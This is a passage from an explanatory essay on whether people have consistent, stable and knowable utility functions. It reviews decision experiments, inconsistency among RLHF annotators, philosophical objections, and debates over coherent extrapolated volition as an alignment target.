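People's choices among bets are fairly orderly, and so are the prices they put on those bets, but no single utility function fits both. This is a limited problem for the claim that people have utility functions, because a function might still fit the choices alone. It is a bigger problem for the claim that we can know those functions, because an observer who had seen only that student's prices would conclude that he wanted the long shot.

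### Rankings that vary without going in circles

People don't always give the same answer when they are asked the same question again, so Loomes and Pogrebna had to repeat their questions. They cite a 1951 experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee offered people a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a larger amount. Each offer came up as many as 14 times over several weeks. One person never accepted when the prize was 7 cents or less and always accepted when it was 16 cents. Between those amounts, he accepted more often as the prize grew.

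This variation makes it harder to say whether somebody's preferences are transitive. Suppose Ana's ranking of pizza toppings changes from day to day, and she has each of these rankings a third of the time:

- onion, pineapple, mushroom
- pineapple, mushroom, onion
- mushroom, onion, pineapple.

Each ranking is transitive, but she chooses onion over pineapple on two days out of three, pineapple over mushroom on two out of three, and mushroom over onion on two out of three. Someone who recorded her usual choice in each pair would think she had cyclic preferences. The company board's cycle arose in the same way, except that the three rankings came from three members instead of one person's three moods.

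There is a condition that Ana's choices must meet if she has some transitive ranking on every occasion. For any three options A, B and C,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

where P is how often she makes each choice. No transitive ranking can agree with all three comparisons, so each day adds at most two, and the average can't exceed two either. Ana's total is exactly two.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) uses conditions of this kind to re-examine the claim that people choose in cycles. Amos Tversky's classic 1969 experiment had supported that claim, but he had first selected the eight students, out of 18, who seemed most likely to choose this way. Regenwetter and colleagues had 18 people choose between pairs of gambles drawn from sets of five, and offered each pair 20 times. Nearly everyone's choices were compatible with having a transitive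 ranking on each occasion. This condition is lenient because it allows the ranking to change as often as necessary. The finding therefore supports the existence of a ranking at any one moment but counts against its stability, even over an afternoon.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested a much larger and more varied group of 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide money between two accounts, knowing that only one account, chosen at random with equal odds, would be paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed with each decision.

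Such choices can contradict each other, much as Alice's fruit trades did. Somebody might choose one division when a second was cheaper, then choose the second when the first was cheaper. If a person's choices contain no such contradictions, directly or through a chain of other choices, some utility function fits them all. Otherwise, economists can calculate how much of the budget they would have to disregard to remove the contradictions. The average participant's figure was about 12%, much lower than random choices would produce. Participants with more consistent choices also tended to be wealthier, even after Choi and colleagues accounted for income and education, although this doesn't show that consistency made them wealthier.

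This is some of the best evidence that a utility function can be a decent model of real people. But the decisions involved only money and two accounts, and the function that fits them need not obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It has to rank the divisions of money correctly, but it can do so without multiplying utilities by probabilities.

### A lottery with a hundred tickets

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to that multiplication in the early 1950s. Imagine a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which you will draw at random. In dollars, the prizes are:

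| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because they would hate to draw ticket 1 and miss out on $1 million they could have had for certain. The same people often choose D over C, because an 11% chance and a 10% chance feel about the same and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million.

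Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who chooses A over B must have

u(1) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1)

and subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(5)

Someone who chooses D over C must have

0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves

0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1)

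which is the opposite. No values of u allow both choices. The table shows why. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by the independence axiom they shouldn't affect either choice. Without them, the two choices are identical.

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It is likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one. People may still break the axiom in experiments that don't find Allais's pattern, because about as many may break it in the opposite direction as in the direction he described.

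People who violate the independence axiom may still regard doing so as a mistake. Allais put his problems to Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, at a conference in Paris in 1952. Savage's answers violated the axiom, but on reflection he decided that he had made a mistake and changed them.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether ordinary people would revise choices that conflicted with axioms they endorsed. They first asked participants which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, using payments that rewarded honest answers. Participants then chose between lotteries, and the experimenters pointed out any conflicts. 83% of participants endorsed a version of the independence axiom, and three quarters of those then violated it. When they saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices to fit the axiom and 16% withdrew their endorsement.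 The rest left the conflict unresolved.

People who resolved the conflict favored the axiom about two to one. But half of those who faced it didn't resolve it, and the results may depend on how people are asked. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure, which presents axioms in the abstract, with one that confronts people about their own choices. Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, took an approach similar to the second. They gave 29 people an argument against the choice they had just made, and violating the axiom remained the most common response. Repeating the experiment with five times as many people and real payments produced the same result.

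These experiments cast doubt on whether people have a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. People could still have the weaker kind, which only has to rank the options and which came close to fitting the Dutch households.

### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these, 72% preferred the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them preferred the certain option.

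If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so the two groups faced the same choice. No student gave contradictory answers, because each read only one version. But if the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently had they read the other version.

One objection is that the two wordings aren't quite equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the certain option better in the first version. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that the effect disappeared when he specified that *exactly* 200 people would be saved, although other researchers have disputed this explanation. The original result replicates well, though usually with a smaller effect.

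A defender of utility functions could also treat the description as part of the outcome, so that "200 saved" and "400 dead" have different utilities. Some function would then fit the students' answers, but it wouldn't help anyone find out which programme the students thought better. Framing therefore casts as much doubt on whether people's utility functions can be known as on whether they exist, because any question has to be worded somehow and the answer may depend on the wording.

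### When people would rather not choose

In most of these experiments, participants had to pick something, so someone with incomplete preferences would look the same as someone with complete ones. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed Preferences Under Uncertainty*, let participants choose between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or leave the choice to a random device. They varied the known odds.

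Someone who is indifferent between the two bets might leave the choice to the device. But she should stop once the known odds improve even slightly, because she would then prefer the known bet. Many participants kept using the device over a range of odds. We would expect this from people who can't rank the bets, as when Ana couldn't rank the Oslo job against the Lisbon one, even with an extra €500. It could also mean that some people like randomising for its own sake, a possibility Cettolin and Riedl take seriously.

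In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti let people say they couldn't rank two gambles. About 40% did so at least once, though rarely. When Nielsen and Rigotti made people choose anyway, they saw more inconsistencies and reversals. So some of the contradictions in other experiments may come from forcing people to express preferences they don't have.

Like the Allais choices, gaps in someone's preferences rule out a utility function, but the gaps aren't contradictory. If people have to choose between options they can't rank, an observer may mistake a guess for a preference.

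### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Consistent answers might also have an arbitrary origin. In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball, two bottles of wine and a box of chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, so 34 became $34, and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each one, knowing that they might really have to buy it.

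The students knew that the digits had nothing to do with the products. Even so, students in the top fifth of numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The digits raised or lowered offers across the products but left the order of similar products intact. Over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

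This is the clearest example of a constructed preference, one that people form while answering a question. Suppose a student with a high number offers $60 for the keyboard and $40 for the trackball, and a student with a low number offers $18 and $12. Neither has contradicted herself, and a utility function could fit each student's answers, but those answers came partly from the digits. Passing a consistency test, as the Dutch households nearly did, doesn't prove that people had the preference before the experimenter asked.

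How often this happens is uncertain. In a related experiment, Ariely and colleagues paid people to listen to unpleasant noises, and the first price the researchers mentioned changed how much people demanded. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated a version of the experiment and found a much smaller effect that could have been due to chance. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found weak effects for everyday goods and lotteries. People may have firmer prices in mind for things they buy often than for noises they have never been paid to hear.

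Constructed preferences aren't always arbitrary either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct preferences from their reasons and values, which may be more settled than the preferences. The students' agreement about which wine was better fits this view. They seem to have had reasons for ranking the wines, but none for naming a particular price.

### Asking again months or years later

Most of the experiments so far took place in one or two sittings. To study stability, researchers repeat a measure on the same people after months or years and calculate a retest correlation. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps their position relative to everyone else and 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1, even though everyone's preferences had changed.

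A low correlation can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose each score is the sum of a fixed taste and some random noise, which is new each time. The retest correlation is then

r = V / (V + N)

where V is how much tastes vary between people and N is how much the noise varies. If V and N are equal, r is only 0.5, even though nobody's tastes have changed at all. So a low correlation shows either that preferences are unstable or that the test measures them badly.

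Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, reviewed earlier research and followed villagers in rural Paraguay for several years. The villagers played games for money that tested their attitudes to risk, patience and generosity. Their choices in these games often poorly predicted their choices years later. Their answers to survey questions about social matters, such as trust, were considerably more stable.

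In *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) found a similar contrast between how people described their willingness to take risks and how they acted in tasks with actual risky choices. They gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. The self-descriptions agreed well enough for the researchers to extract a general tendency, which had a retest correlation of about 0.85 among the 109 participants who returned six months later. Results from the tasks were less stable and hardly agreed with one another.

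The largest study, Bagaïni and colleagues' *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of the Temporal Stability and Convergent Validity of Risk Preference Measures* (2025), combined data on 358 measures from more than 579,000 people. People's stated attitudes to risk, and how often they reported taking risks, were more stable over time than their behavior in experimental tasks. Stability also depended on people's age and the kind of risk. Different measures agreed so little that Bagaïni and colleagues doubt they all measure the same thing.

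These results support a modest kind of stability, in that some people are reliably more willing to take risks than others. But a general tendency to take risks isn't a utility function, because it isn't enough to predict whether Ana would swap a banana for a 70% chance of an apple. People's answers are least stable on the tasks that come closest to measuring such choices. If that instability is mostly noise, Ana's utility function may be perfectly stable but hard to know, because one short test won't be enough to find it.

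### People who rate AI answers

Developers train language models partly on ratings from people called annotators, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked whether these ratings reflect preferences at all. Their suspicion comes from survey research in the 1960s by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly random answers to the same political question months apart. These people may have had no opinion and answered to be polite.

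Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two existing sets of ratings. In one of them, PRISM, people rated answers from language models. One person saw the greeting "Hello" with the same friendly reply three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. The 14 included an annotator who rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54, since the answer could seem balanced or evasive. These labels depend on the researchers' reading of each case. The 44 cases also can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers chose them for being inconsistent.

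The other set, PluriHarms, is better for that. Its 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, again on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from wording. The same person's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 15 points or less in 70.8%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to raise a nuclear reactor's output while overriding its safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. With so few pairs, these percentages could easily differ for other topics.

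To see whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they compared how much the ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of the same annotator's ratings:

inconsistency = variance within the theme ÷ expected variance in a random set of the same size

A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to the ratings. Most annotators scored below 1, so their ratings had at least some structure. On average, the more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Age, income, politics and other traits were weak predictors of who would be inconsistent.

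Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. They simulated votes by drawing five annotators at a time and counting a request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. According to their appendix, the verdict differed from the full group's on 17 requests when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% may therefore overstate the effect of removing inconsistent annotators.

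This measure also has a weakness that the repeated greetings don't, because some requests within a theme are worse than others. An annotator who rates a mild question about self-harm 10 and a dangerous one 90 may be paying close attention, but her ratings will vary a lot within the theme. Someone who rates everything about self-harm at 95 will look very consistent. So a developer who removes the "inconsistent" half of annotators may be removing noise, or may be removing people who draw finer distinctions and find fewer requests harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model, the part of the system that learns to predict human ratings. We can't tell from the ratings alone which half better expresses what people think is harmful.

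## Philosophical objections and the appeal to reflection

Several philosophers and economists doubt that developers can solve the problem of annotators contradicting themselves by giving them more time and better information. Some argue that even a careful, well-informed person could lack a utility function. Others think that we shouldn't infer what someone values from their preferences, or that no single function can represent people who disagree.

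### A lawyer or a clarinettist

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, explains why with what she calls the small improvement argument. Suppose Ana faces Raz's choice. Let A be the legal career, A+ the same career with slightly better pay, and B the musical career. Judging by how good each would be for her overall:

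1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, because it is better than A.
5. So A and B are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

Ana's choice between jobs in Lisbon and Oslo had the same structure, but that example was about what she happened to prefer, while Chang's argument is about how good the options are. If Chang is right, Ana may have gaps in her preferences because she sees the options accurately, and it would be odd to tell her to fill them in.

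Someone might reply that one of the careers is better, or that they are exactly equal, and Ana just doesn't know which. Chang answers with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. You try both, and neither tastes better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. You can't be missing much information, because you are the authority on how things taste to you.

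Careers are a harder case, since Ana is no authority on how her life as a musician would go. Chang says Ana can act on the belief that neither career is better without knowing it is true, as long as she is certain enough. In the same way, you might be certain enough that you turned off the kitchen lights that you don't go back to check. This argument is less convincing than the dessert example. That example shows that such gaps are possible, but not how many difficult career choices involve one.

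Another reply, associated with the philosopher John Broome, is that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is. One career is better than the other, or they are equally good, but it is indeterminate which of these is true, just as it may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On this view, Ana could have many utility functions, one for each way of making "better" precise. That is closer to having a single utility function, but nothing would make any one of them the right one.

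Chang thinks the careers are comparable but "on a par", meaning that they differ in value but neither is better. Numbers can't represent this, because if two numbers differ, one is larger. So if Ana's preferences follow the values of her options, no utility function fits those preferences, whether the careers are on a par or incomparable.

Chang thinks that someone in this position can give herself a reason to choose by committing to one option. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, imagines someone who could become a physician or a philosopher. She commits to medicine because she wants to be the kind of person who takes responsibility for others. An observer would find it hard to tell her apart from someone who had preferred medicine all along.

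Gaps also cause trouble when the outcome is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a puzzle by Caspar Hare, which we can adapt to Ana's careers. She must choose between two offers before someone tosses a coin:

| Offer | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | Law, with a bonus | Music, with a bonus |
| Y | Music, no bonus | Law, no bonus |

Both offers give Ana an even chance of each career, and only X comes with a bonus, so X looks better. But if the coin lands heads, she can't say that law with a bonus is better than music, and if it lands tails, she can't say that music with a bonus is better than law. An assistant choosing for her would have to decide which of these arguments to follow. Expected utility theory can't help, because it assumes that she can rank the two careers.

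People can still make some important comparisons. Chang points out that a lifetime achievement adds more to your well-being than an apple pie does, even though no unit measures both. Likewise, Ana may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music but still strongly prefer either to being killed.

### Choosing to become a parent

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some decisions defeat expected utility theory because nobody can know in advance how much they would value the result. Her main example is having a child. As Villiger presents it, the argument has three premises:

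- To choose by expected utility, you need some idea of how much you would value each outcome.
- How much you would value being a parent depends partly on what it is like.
- You can find out what it is like only by becoming one.

So a childless person can't use expected utility to decide rationally whether to have a child. Paul also points out that parenthood may change what people value. Someone who loves going out to parties may, a few years later, prefer a family game night at home. Decision theory doesn't specify how much weight she should give the preferences she expects to have later.

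An obvious suggestion is to ask parents. Villiger replies that their answers are hard to use, because different people's utility scales don't line up. If Ben gives parenthood 80, Ana learns nothing until she can match two points on his scale with two on hers. Suppose she somehow knew that his 0 was her 20 and his 100 was her 70. Then his 80 would be

20 + 0.8 × (70 − 20) = 60

on her scale. Villiger thinks that no such matching points exist, and that an AI with access to everyone's answers would have the same problem.

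This is a demanding standard. Ana doesn't need an exact number to make a sensible decision, and Villiger allows that rational people can rely on approximations. If nearly all the parents who resemble her say they are glad they had children, that is surely evidence of how she would feel. But it is weaker than it looks if having children changed what those parents valued.

Paul's argument doesn't prove that Ana lacks a utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't require preferences to be well informed, so Ana could rank every gamble involving parenthood, and satisfy all four axioms, without any idea what parenthood is like. Buchak's formalists would say that she has a utility function. Psychological realists would have more trouble saying so, because she seems to have nothing in her mind to base one on.

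The change in Ana's values is a problem for stability on either view. Even an AI that knew both her utility function before the child and the one after wouldn't know which to use when advising her.

### Staying for the vote or for a sick mother

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to starting from preferences at all. They call preference a "thin" concept because it records only that someone ranks one option above another. Concepts like beauty, humour and health are "thick" because they describe something as well as evaluate it. People construct their preferences from reasons that involve thick concepts, and a list of preferences omits those reasons. Without them, we probably can't predict how someone would judge a new option in a way that she would endorse.

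One example is a person who could stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose she stays. Her recorded preference is the same whether she stayed for the right to vote or to look after her sick mother, but in the first case she might happily move to a richer democracy next year, and in the second she wouldn't.

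Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling such decisions in three stages. The person evaluates each option separately by each value, such as freedom and security. She tries to weigh the values against each other, which they call commensurating them. She then decides using whatever ranking results. Sometimes the weighing fails, which leaves a gap in her preferences.

A defender of utility functions could accept most of this and write

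u = a × freedom + b × security

where a and b are the weights she gives to the two values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this kind of formula and think it isn't enough. It assumes that she can always weigh her values against each other, which is the assumption that Raz's and Chang's examples challenge. They also doubt that evaluative concepts are simple features that a program could read off a situation. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, you have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier.

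But a function can have inputs that are hard to calculate. Because helpfulness is hard to judge, a person's utility function is harder to discover, though she may still have one. The three-stage model produces a ranking, and numbers can represent that ranking where it is complete and consistent. So except where the ranking has gaps, this objection is mainly about whether the utility function can be known. Researchers who want to learn what someone values should study her reasons as well as her choices.

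*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. It may overstate how common this is in the field, because its sample came from papers that cited four influential ones, most of which were about training AI on human preferences or feedback.

### Looking for the rational agent inside

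When behavioural economists find people making inconsistent choices, they often try to work out what those people would have chosen without their errors, then treat the corrected choices as the people's true preferences. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this practice in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They think it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's consistent preferences before they become choices. Muehlhauser and Helm's "hidden" utility function is a similar idea.

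The argument against this picture is that correcting someone's errors reveals consistent preferences only if she would have them without the errors. Psychology gives us no general reason to expect that she would, so economists aren't entitled to assume that there is a true ranking beneath the errors.

Suppose Ana takes whichever the cafeteria puts at the front, cake or fruit. It is hard to say what mistake she is making, since she knows what both foods are and hasn't miscalculated anything. Even with unlimited attention and intelligence, she might feel more like eating whichever she saw first. If so, an economist would have no error to remove and no true preference to find.

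People sometimes see their own inconsistent choices as errors. Savage and a third of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed choices that conflicted with an axiom they accepted, so the standard that made those choices mistakes was their own. The objection is more troubling for the half who left the conflict unresolved, because an economist who corrected their choices would have to decide which part of their thinking to keep.

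### A playground or a fire station

These objections concern one person at a time, but a group can have trade-offs of its own. In *The Irrational Decision*, a history of mathematical approaches to decision-making, Recht (2026) argues that only humans can resolve fundamentally political or value-based questions, though he thinks mathematical methods are very powerful for suitable problems. In a review of the book, Bultheel (2026) describes the idea of rationality it discusses as making decisions almost mathematically to optimise some benefit.

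To optimise something, an engineer needs a cost function, which gives each option a number to minimise. It is a utility function with the sign reversed. Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, another review of the book, gives the example of a town that can afford either a playground, which would please parents, or a fire station, which would protect businesses. The review also quotes Recht's remark, made elsewhere, that "we can't optimize a trade-off".

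Suppose the playground would leave families with no unmet needs but leave a fire risk of 10, while the fire station would remove the fire risk but leave families with unmet needs of 6. The town could use the cost function

cost = w × unmet needs + (1 − w) × fire risk

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the families' needs matter. The playground then costs 10(1 − w) and the fire station costs 6w. A computer can work out that the playground wins if w is above 0.625, but it can't work out what w should be. If parents and shopkeepers disagree about w, more computing power won't settle their argument.

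Optimisation could still help the town by ruling out a plan that costs more than the playground and serves both groups worse, much as it could stop Robert from wasting his hospital budget. The residents could also vote on w and let a computer choose the plan, but the vote would already have settled the trade-off. Recht's argument is strongest against the idea that humanity has a utility function that someone could calculate. It doesn't count against individual utility functions, since every parent and shopkeeper could have a consistent one.

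### What Fred would want

The main rationalist reply is that the preferences that matter are those people would have on reflection. People may contradict themselves today, and they may disagree partly because they have the facts wrong or haven't thought for long enough. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) is the best-known version of this idea. Yudkowsky did not assume that people are consistent, and wrote in the same paper that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions".

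He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and can have box A or box B. Fred thinks the diamond is in A, so he asks for A, but it is really in B. There is an obvious sense in which Fred wants B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, and he calls the process of working it out extrapolation. An AI that followed CEV would extrapolate the volitions of everyone alive by estimating what they would want under four conditions:

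- They knew more. Fred would ask for box B.
- They thought faster. Someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is to protect others, but really he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.
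- They had grown up further together. The AI would take account of how people change each other's minds, instead of imagining each of them alone in a padded cell.

The AI would then look for wishes that agree, considering how strong and clear they are as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky thinks that a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. People's extrapolated wishes would also determine which desires count, so if Fred wouldn't want some desire of his to influence the result, the AI should leave it out.

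Yudkowsky expected the extrapolation to be messy and described three ways it could go wrong. Spread means the result is unpredictable, as when the AI can predict only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle means your wishes contradict each other, as when you wouldn't want a banana if you were given one but would complain if you weren't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you now, and it ranges from wishes you would accept as soon as you heard them to wishes you would find incomprehensible.

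All three should make the AI more cautious about acting, and more cautious about making things happen than about preventing them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky says this might not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake today, but it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should leave their options open. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should stop and call a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing.

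The AI wouldn't have to predict each person exactly. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposal, without knowing how a particular person would decide. He also considers a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the outcome before the AI acts and can only approve or stop it.

While writing the paper, Yudkowsky came to see the rules about agreement and caution as provisional, because they might make it too hard for people to replace a bad starting procedure. He decided that CEV's main purpose was to find out what procedure people would want instead.

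### Whether reflection has one destination

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) doesn't require each person's values to converge on a utility function. Ana could reflect for a thousand years and still find careers in law and music on a par, and an AI following CEV could leave that choice to her. But if what she would want after reflection depends on how she reflects, the AI may have no single answer to find.

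Suppose Ana wishes she were more loyal to her family and also more impartial between her family and strangers. If she becomes more loyal first, she may come to see impartiality as coldness and stop wanting it. If she becomes more impartial first, she may come to see loyalty as favouritism. Either way she ends up content with her values, and each version of her could say that the other had changed for the worse.

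Yudkowsky recognized that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and he was prepared to accept this as long as the result was a good place to live. He also said that people's idea of wisdom should improve in steps. You can ask what you would count as wise if you knew more, then ask what that wiser person would count as wise, but you can't start from the judgement of a self you haven't yet defined. He would let programmers try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no agreement, provided that they didn't search through many procedures for a result they liked.

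A LessWrong post titled *CEV* argues that the order matters for groups too. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way. They would differ more in how they voted, and even more if they could redesign the universe. So the further an AI extrapolates their ideals, the less they may agree. The post suggests finding the wishes that people share first and extrapolating only those.

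One commenter answered that extrapolation would mostly remove this sort of abstract thinking. The AI would imagine the Christian sharing its expectations about particular situations he might live through, rather than telling him that God doesn't exist and watching him argue. The commenter was unsure how much weight to give people's stated principles compared with their urges. Another commenter thought that people would compromise on shared goals, since cooperation has increased over history. Neither reply shows that people would converge, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that could, because nobody has reflected for as long or with as much knowledge as CEV requires.

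Yudkowsky was optimistic partly because he thought many disagreements rest on factual mistakes. He also thought that benevolent wishes reinforce each other, while hatreds tend to cancel out because groups that hate each other have conflicting wishes. This is plausible for some conflicts, but it doesn't help when both sides know the facts and mean well, as the parents and shopkeepers might. Yudkowsky accepted that the extrapolation might find nothing that humanity can be said to want, and said that programmers shouldn't then force it to produce an answer.

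### Who chooses the procedure

Someone must decide what counts as knowing more or becoming a better person before the AI can extrapolate anything. That choice affects the result, so it is a value judgement. Yudkowsky conceded this: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later defence of the idea, admits that even terms like "know more" seem value-laden.

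The designers also have to decide whose wishes to include. Arbital recommends everyone now alive, because that is a simple group for people to agree on, and because those people could decide on reflection to give weight to animals or the dead. A commenter there lists some alternatives, which are to weight people by their current influence, to include every human who has ever lived, or to include everyone who would exist in future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these is so natural that nobody could argue for another.

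The rule for combining wishes can matter even more. Arbital discusses a model in which people's extrapolated selves bargain, and if the bargaining fails, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in a hell that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Give heaven a value of 1, nothing at all a value of 0, and hell a value of −100. If every other dictator would create heaven, the lottery is worth

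0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to the remaining 99%. They would do slightly better with nothing, so the 1% could demand practically the whole future in exchange for not creating hell. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits this objection to Thomas Cederborg and agrees that it rules out using the lottery as a starting point.

Another worry is that most people might be selfish even on reflection. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Arbital suggests approving or rejecting the result based on the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project. If the result is rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of people that would act with no concern for others if they had the power. If the second result is also rejected, the AI would shut down. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives the contributors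 a veto that everyone else lacks.

Defenders say people can agree on a procedure while disagreeing about its results. Arbital compares two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, but both might be happy to let the AI work out the mass from the evidence. The comparison works only if people are asking the same question. Both scientists are asking about the same quantity, but Arbital itself describes it as unlikely that everyone's moral questions are the same underneath.

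### Paperclips and pizza toppings

The defenders' best answer is to have the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should protect people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. It doesn't need a complete ranking of possible futures from any individual or from humanity as a whole.

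The same approach helps with inconsistent individuals. Arbital considers someone with Ana's circular preferences among onion, pineapple and mushroom, and suggests several ways to help her. The AI could give her whichever slice she would take if she saw all three at once, or the one she would enjoy most. It could explain the circle to her and ask what she wants. Or it could let her choose her own toppings and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous, since she definitely prefers that. Unlike the AI that imposed the ranking onion, pineapple, mushroom, this AI wouldn't have to pretend that her preferences were consistent.

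This gives up much of what someone might have wanted from CEV. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want "emergency first aid" from it, not an AI that makes all of humanity's decisions. The AI also can't always stay neutral by doing nothing when people disagree. For example, people might disagree, even on reflection, about whether anyone with enough computing power may create and torture artificial people. If the AI does nothing, the torture can go ahead.

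Arbital answers that, in cases like this, a small group with a strong objection could outweigh a majority who don't care much. That seems reasonable, but the designers would have to decide how to compare the strength of different people's wishes. In any case, Arbital suggests that developers make their first advanced AI a system that carries out limited tasks, and turn to CEV only when they are extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue such a complicated goal.

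## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what people want

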